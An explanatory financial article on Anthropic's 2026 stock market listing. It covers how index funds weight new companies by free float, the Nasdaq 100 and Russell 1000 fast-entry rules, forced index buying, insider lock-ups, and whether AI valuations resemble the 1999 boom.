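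Secondary trades in July implied a valuation of $1.2 trillion for Anthropic, less than the public paid in November, even though scarcity should have made the private price too high. Backers had also mentioned $2 trillion and $3 trillion, which proved too high for the IPO, but they hadn't traded at those prices. One company can't settle the question, because demand for Anthropic's shares may have kept rising.

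Anthropic's accounts may also help OpenAI set a better-informed price. PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes, quoted in TechFinitive's *Anthropic’s IPO is a milestone for AI*, said OpenAI now had "a free option to watch how institutional investors react" before choosing its own price.

### How an index fund buys a new company

An index fund copies an index, which is a published list of shares such as the S&P 500, and holds each share in proportion to its weight in the list. The manager doesn't judge whether a share is cheap. When a company joins the index, the fund has to buy its shares.

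Most index providers weight companies by free float, the value of the shares that people can freely trade. Suppose Larch has listed. Its million shares cost $30 each, but the founders and staff hold 900,000 of them. That leaves 100,000 shares to trade, so its free float is $3 million. The tradable shares of the other companies in the index are worth $297 million, so Larch's weight is 1 per cent of the $300 million total.

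Suppose funds with $60 million copy this index. When Larch joins, they sell 1 per cent of everything else they own and spend the $600,000 on Larch. That buys 20,000 shares, a fifth of Larch's tradable shares.

If the provider counted all of Larch's shares instead, Larch's weight would be 9.2 per cent, and the funds would need $5.5 million of its shares when only $3 million were available. This is why free float matters so much when a company sells a small part of itself. The Star's *SpaceX set for fast entry into US, global indexes* (2026) put SpaceX's tradable shares at about $70 billion, or 4 per cent of a company worth $1.75 trillion.

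### The new entry rules of 2026

Nasdaq, which runs a stock exchange and the Nasdaq 100 index, changed its rules for adding newly listed companies to the index on 1 May 2026. Until then, a new company had to wait at least three months to join, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX, Big IPOs Are Set to Gain Fast Entry to Nasdaq 100* (2026). Now a company can join after 15 trading days if its full market value would place it among the index's 40 largest members. Invesco's *An evolving index for an evolving market* adds that Nasdaq ranks a newly listed company at the end of its seventh trading day, and that no existing member has to leave.

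FTSE Russell, which runs the Russell 1000 index of large American companies, followed on 26 May. It used to add new listings once a quarter, but a company large enough for its top 500 can now join after its fifth day of trading.

| Index | Wait after listing | Free float | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100, old rule | At least 3 months | At least 10%, then weighted at full listed value | Not required |
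| Nasdaq 100, since May 2026 | 15 trading days for the largest | No minimum, but a low float limits the weight | Not required |
| Russell 1000, since May 2026 | 5 trading days for the largest | At least 5%, weighted by float | Not required |
| S&P 500, unchanged | 12 months | At least 10%, weighted by float | Required in the latest quarter and over the last four combined |

SpaceX's 4 per cent was below FTSE Russell's minimum. But under its technical notice, FTSE Russell also accepts a company if the end of restrictions on insiders' sales will raise that figure above 5 per cent within a year. SpaceX began trading on 12 June and joined the Russell 1000 after the close on 26 June, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). It entered the Nasdaq 100 less than a month after its debut.

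Anthropic has had to wait longer than SpaceX. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) gave 11 December as its likely date for joining the Russell 1000 and 21 December for the Nasdaq 100, because both index providers could add it in their scheduled December reviews. Nasdaq confirmed the 21 December date on 3 December.

The delay may be expensive for index fund investors. Yoshimoto and McCarthy, who work on the Russell indexes, argue in *Faster large-cap entry to the Russell* that waiting until after the fifth day should avoid the volatility that follows an IPO. Anthropic's shares closed below $83 on their fifth day, 25 November. By 3 December they were at $121.04, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). A fund that buys at that price pays at least 45 per cent more than on the fifth day.

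#### Did Nasdaq loosen its standards?

Nasdaq's new rule is stricter than the old one for some companies and looser for others. It weights a company with a low free float at up to three times that float, down from the five times Nasdaq first proposed (Nasdaq, 2026). A company with a 12 per cent float used to enter the index at its full listed value and now enters at 36 per cent of it. A company with a 4 per cent float, which the old rule excluded, now enters at 12 per cent of its value.

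Anthropic is probably in the second group. It sold about 1.13 billion of its roughly 13 billion issued shares to the public, a float of between 8 and 9 per cent. By that rough count, it would have fallen below the old minimum.

In the Larch example, a weight of three times the float would make the funds buy $1.8 million of shares, nearly 60 per cent of those available to trade. Real index funds own a much smaller part of the market than those in the example, so the effect is weaker, but it is still three times what ordinary float weighting would produce.

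Asset managers mostly supported faster entry to the index when Nasdaq consulted them. Several individual investors objected, in nearly identical letters, that it could steer savers' money into unproven or overvalued shares. Nasdaq also had a commercial reason to make the change. According to MarketWatch, some companies have moved their listings to its exchange for the chance to join the index.

FTSE Russell's rule is less of a break with the past. Yoshimoto and McCarthy point out that its FTSE 100 index of British shares has had fast entry for large companies since 1984. The Russell indexes have never required companies to make a profit.

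S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) considered similar exceptions for the S&P 500 and rejected them all in June, reasoning that size alone should not excuse a company from the tests. It loosened the free-float rule only for its broader total-market indexes. Wealth Professional's *S&P holds firm on profitability and locks SpaceX out of the 500* observed that rejecting the exceptions spared funds with trillions of dollars from having to buy an unprofitable company.

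Anthropic will probably have to wait until late 2027. It can't complete 12 months of trading before November 2027. Its net losses for the first three quarters of 2026, mostly accounting charges on convertible notes, also won't fully drop out of the four-quarter total until it reports results for the third quarter of 2027.

#### How much forced buying there will be

Estimates of how much Anthropic stock Nasdaq 100 funds would buy vary widely. *Anthropic Joins the Nasdaq-100* (Faisal, 2026) cites $4.6 billion from Bloomberg Intelligence. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) relays $6 billion, and Parekh relays more than $12 billion from JPMorgan. The shares Anthropic sold to the public were worth about $136 billion on 3 December, so the funds would buy between 3 and 9 per cent of them.

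Funds that follow other indexes will buy too. Shortly before the IPO, the bank Berenberg expected more than $19 billion of index buying in the first month, and the research firm Intropic estimated it at 29 per cent of the shares on offer. Both made their estimates when Anthropic planned to sell fewer shares than it eventually sold.

Buying on that scale could raise the share price, and with it the company's market value. But traders had known the likely dates since mid-November and could buy early to sell to the funds later. Some of the rally at the start of December may have come from such trades, though there is no way to tell how much.

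Parekh compares savers in index funds to geese force-fed for foie gras. The comparison is fair in that the funds have to buy at any price, but it overstates how much they have to buy. If Nasdaq 100 funds with $800 billion buy $6 billion of Anthropic, a saver with $1,000 in such a fund will own $7.50 of it, or about $15 on JPMorgan's estimate. William Blair, an American investment firm, expected SpaceX to make up about 0.11 per cent of the Russell 1000, which is $1.10 in every $1,000.

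### When insiders can sell

Lock-ups on insiders' shares keep the free float small. They commonly last about six months, though some shares are sometimes released earlier. When lock-ups end, the supply of tradable shares can rise sharply.

Index funds will buy some of the extra shares, because a larger float raises the company's weight in the index. William Blair therefore expects index funds to buy SpaceX in stages. In the Larch example, the funds own a fifth of the free float. If all 900,000 of the insiders' shares became tradable, the funds would need to buy at most about 180,000. If insiders wanted to sell 400,000, they would have to find other buyers for at least 220,000, probably at a lower price.

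Under Nasdaq's rule, this support also ends early. Once a company's float reaches a third of its shares, three times the float equals its full value, so a larger float no longer raises its weight. When insiders sell after that point, Nasdaq 100 funds make no matching purchases.

Roughly 12 billion of Anthropic's issued shares were outside the public offering. If their holders sold 5 per cent of them at $120, they would raise about $70 billion, nearly four times the forced index buying that Berenberg expected in the first month. Many may keep their shares, as almost all existing shareholders did at the IPO. But the price in early December came from trading in less than a tenth of the company, and the owners of most of the rest have yet to sell.

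### A third of the index in seven companies

An ordinary saver's exposure to AI comes mostly from companies that listed years ago. In August 2026 the "Magnificent Seven" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) were together worth $23.7 trillion. Breakwave Advisors put the S&P 500 at nearly $70 trillion in June, so these seven made up about a third of it. That is a larger share than the ten largest companies had in early 2000, near the peak of the dot-com boom, when they made up roughly 27 per cent.

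Someone who puts $1,000 into an S&P 500 fund has about $340 in seven companies, most of which are spending heavily on AI or selling the equipment for it. The fund buys in proportion to market value, and those companies' values rose faster than the rest, so the saver ends up with this concentration without choosing it.

Profits explain much of the concentration. Alphabet, Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia made up about a quarter of the index's value in August. They earned almost $500 billion in their last full financial years, which is nearly a fifth of the whole index's earnings as estimated from its trailing price-to-earnings ratio of 26.4. Investors paid more per dollar of profit for these four than for the average company, but the premium was modest for businesses that had been growing faster.

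New listings have added little to this concentration so far, because neither SpaceX nor Anthropic is in the S&P 500. State Street, which manages index funds, calculated in the spring that SpaceX, OpenAI, ByteDance, Anthropic and Stripe would together make up 7.3 per cent of the index if all their shares were tradable, but less than 0.5 per cent counting only the shares likely to be tradable. It valued Anthropic at only $380 billion, so the 7.3 per cent figure would now be considerably higher. Concentration could increase a good deal over several years as lock-ups end.

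### Unusual growth, an old-fashioned boom or looser standards?

The case that investors are responding normally to unusual growth rests on Anthropic's revenue. The Irish Times reported in June that sales were growing by about 130 per cent a quarter. As sales grew, the revenue multiple investors paid roughly halved between September 2025 and the IPO, whereas one would expect it to rise in a mania.

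People who see a repeat of earlier booms point to the number of new shares. In December 2025 the fund manager Owen Lamont told The Irish Times that companies' net sales of shares were "arguably the single best predictor of long-term stock returns". Net sales had surged in 1999, when insiders sold and the public bought. Lamont saw no bubble in late 2025 because large American companies were mostly buying back their own shares.

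By the following autumn, that evidence had weakened. In October, The Irish Times' *Never mind the ‘risk to humanity’, Anthropic’s IPO raises more prosaic concerns* (2026) warned that too much stock could come to market. Two days after Anthropic's debut, the newspaper's *Anthropic’s IPO adds to warning signs of an AI bubble* (2026) suggested that the surge in new shares could mean the market was overpriced.

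Lamont measures net sales, though, and buybacks are still very large. Breakwave puts them at $1 trillion a year for large American companies. SpaceX and Anthropic together raised about $195 billion, a fifth of that amount, including Anthropic's sale to seven technology companies. Anthropic's insiders also sold very little, unlike insiders in 1999. If they sell heavily once their lock-ups end, the resemblance to 1999 will be much closer.

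Past IPO results are another reason for buyers to be cautious. Analytics Insight cites Reuters data showing that about three quarters of recent large IPOs did worse than the S&P 500. SpaceX closed its first day of trading with a market value of $2.1 trillion, which had fallen to about $1.95 trillion by November.

The evidence that standards have loosened is mixed. Nasdaq admitted companies it would previously have kept out, and investors accepted forecasts for 2028 as a basis for today's price. But S&P kept its profit test, and investors were already buying unprofitable companies in 1999. Buyers of the Nifty Fifty in 1972 also paid, on average, well over the 30 times earnings that worried the columnist in August.

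Anthropic's IPO price favours the growth explanation, though not strongly. After the company reported slower growth, the valuation investors expected fell by at least a quarter. Investors who had stopped caring about results would not have reacted that way. But August's talk of $2 trillion came from people with shares to sell, and companies often price an IPO below what the public would pay. On the first day of trading, some buyers paid a third more than the IPO price.

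The rally that followed fits the growth explanation less well. Between 24 November and 3 December the shares rose by nearly 50 per cent, although Anthropic had published no new accounts. Its business can't have changed that much in six trading days. Three things could each have contributed, all of a kind familiar to investors in 1999: a small free float, traders buying ahead of the index funds, and a change of mood about OpenAI.
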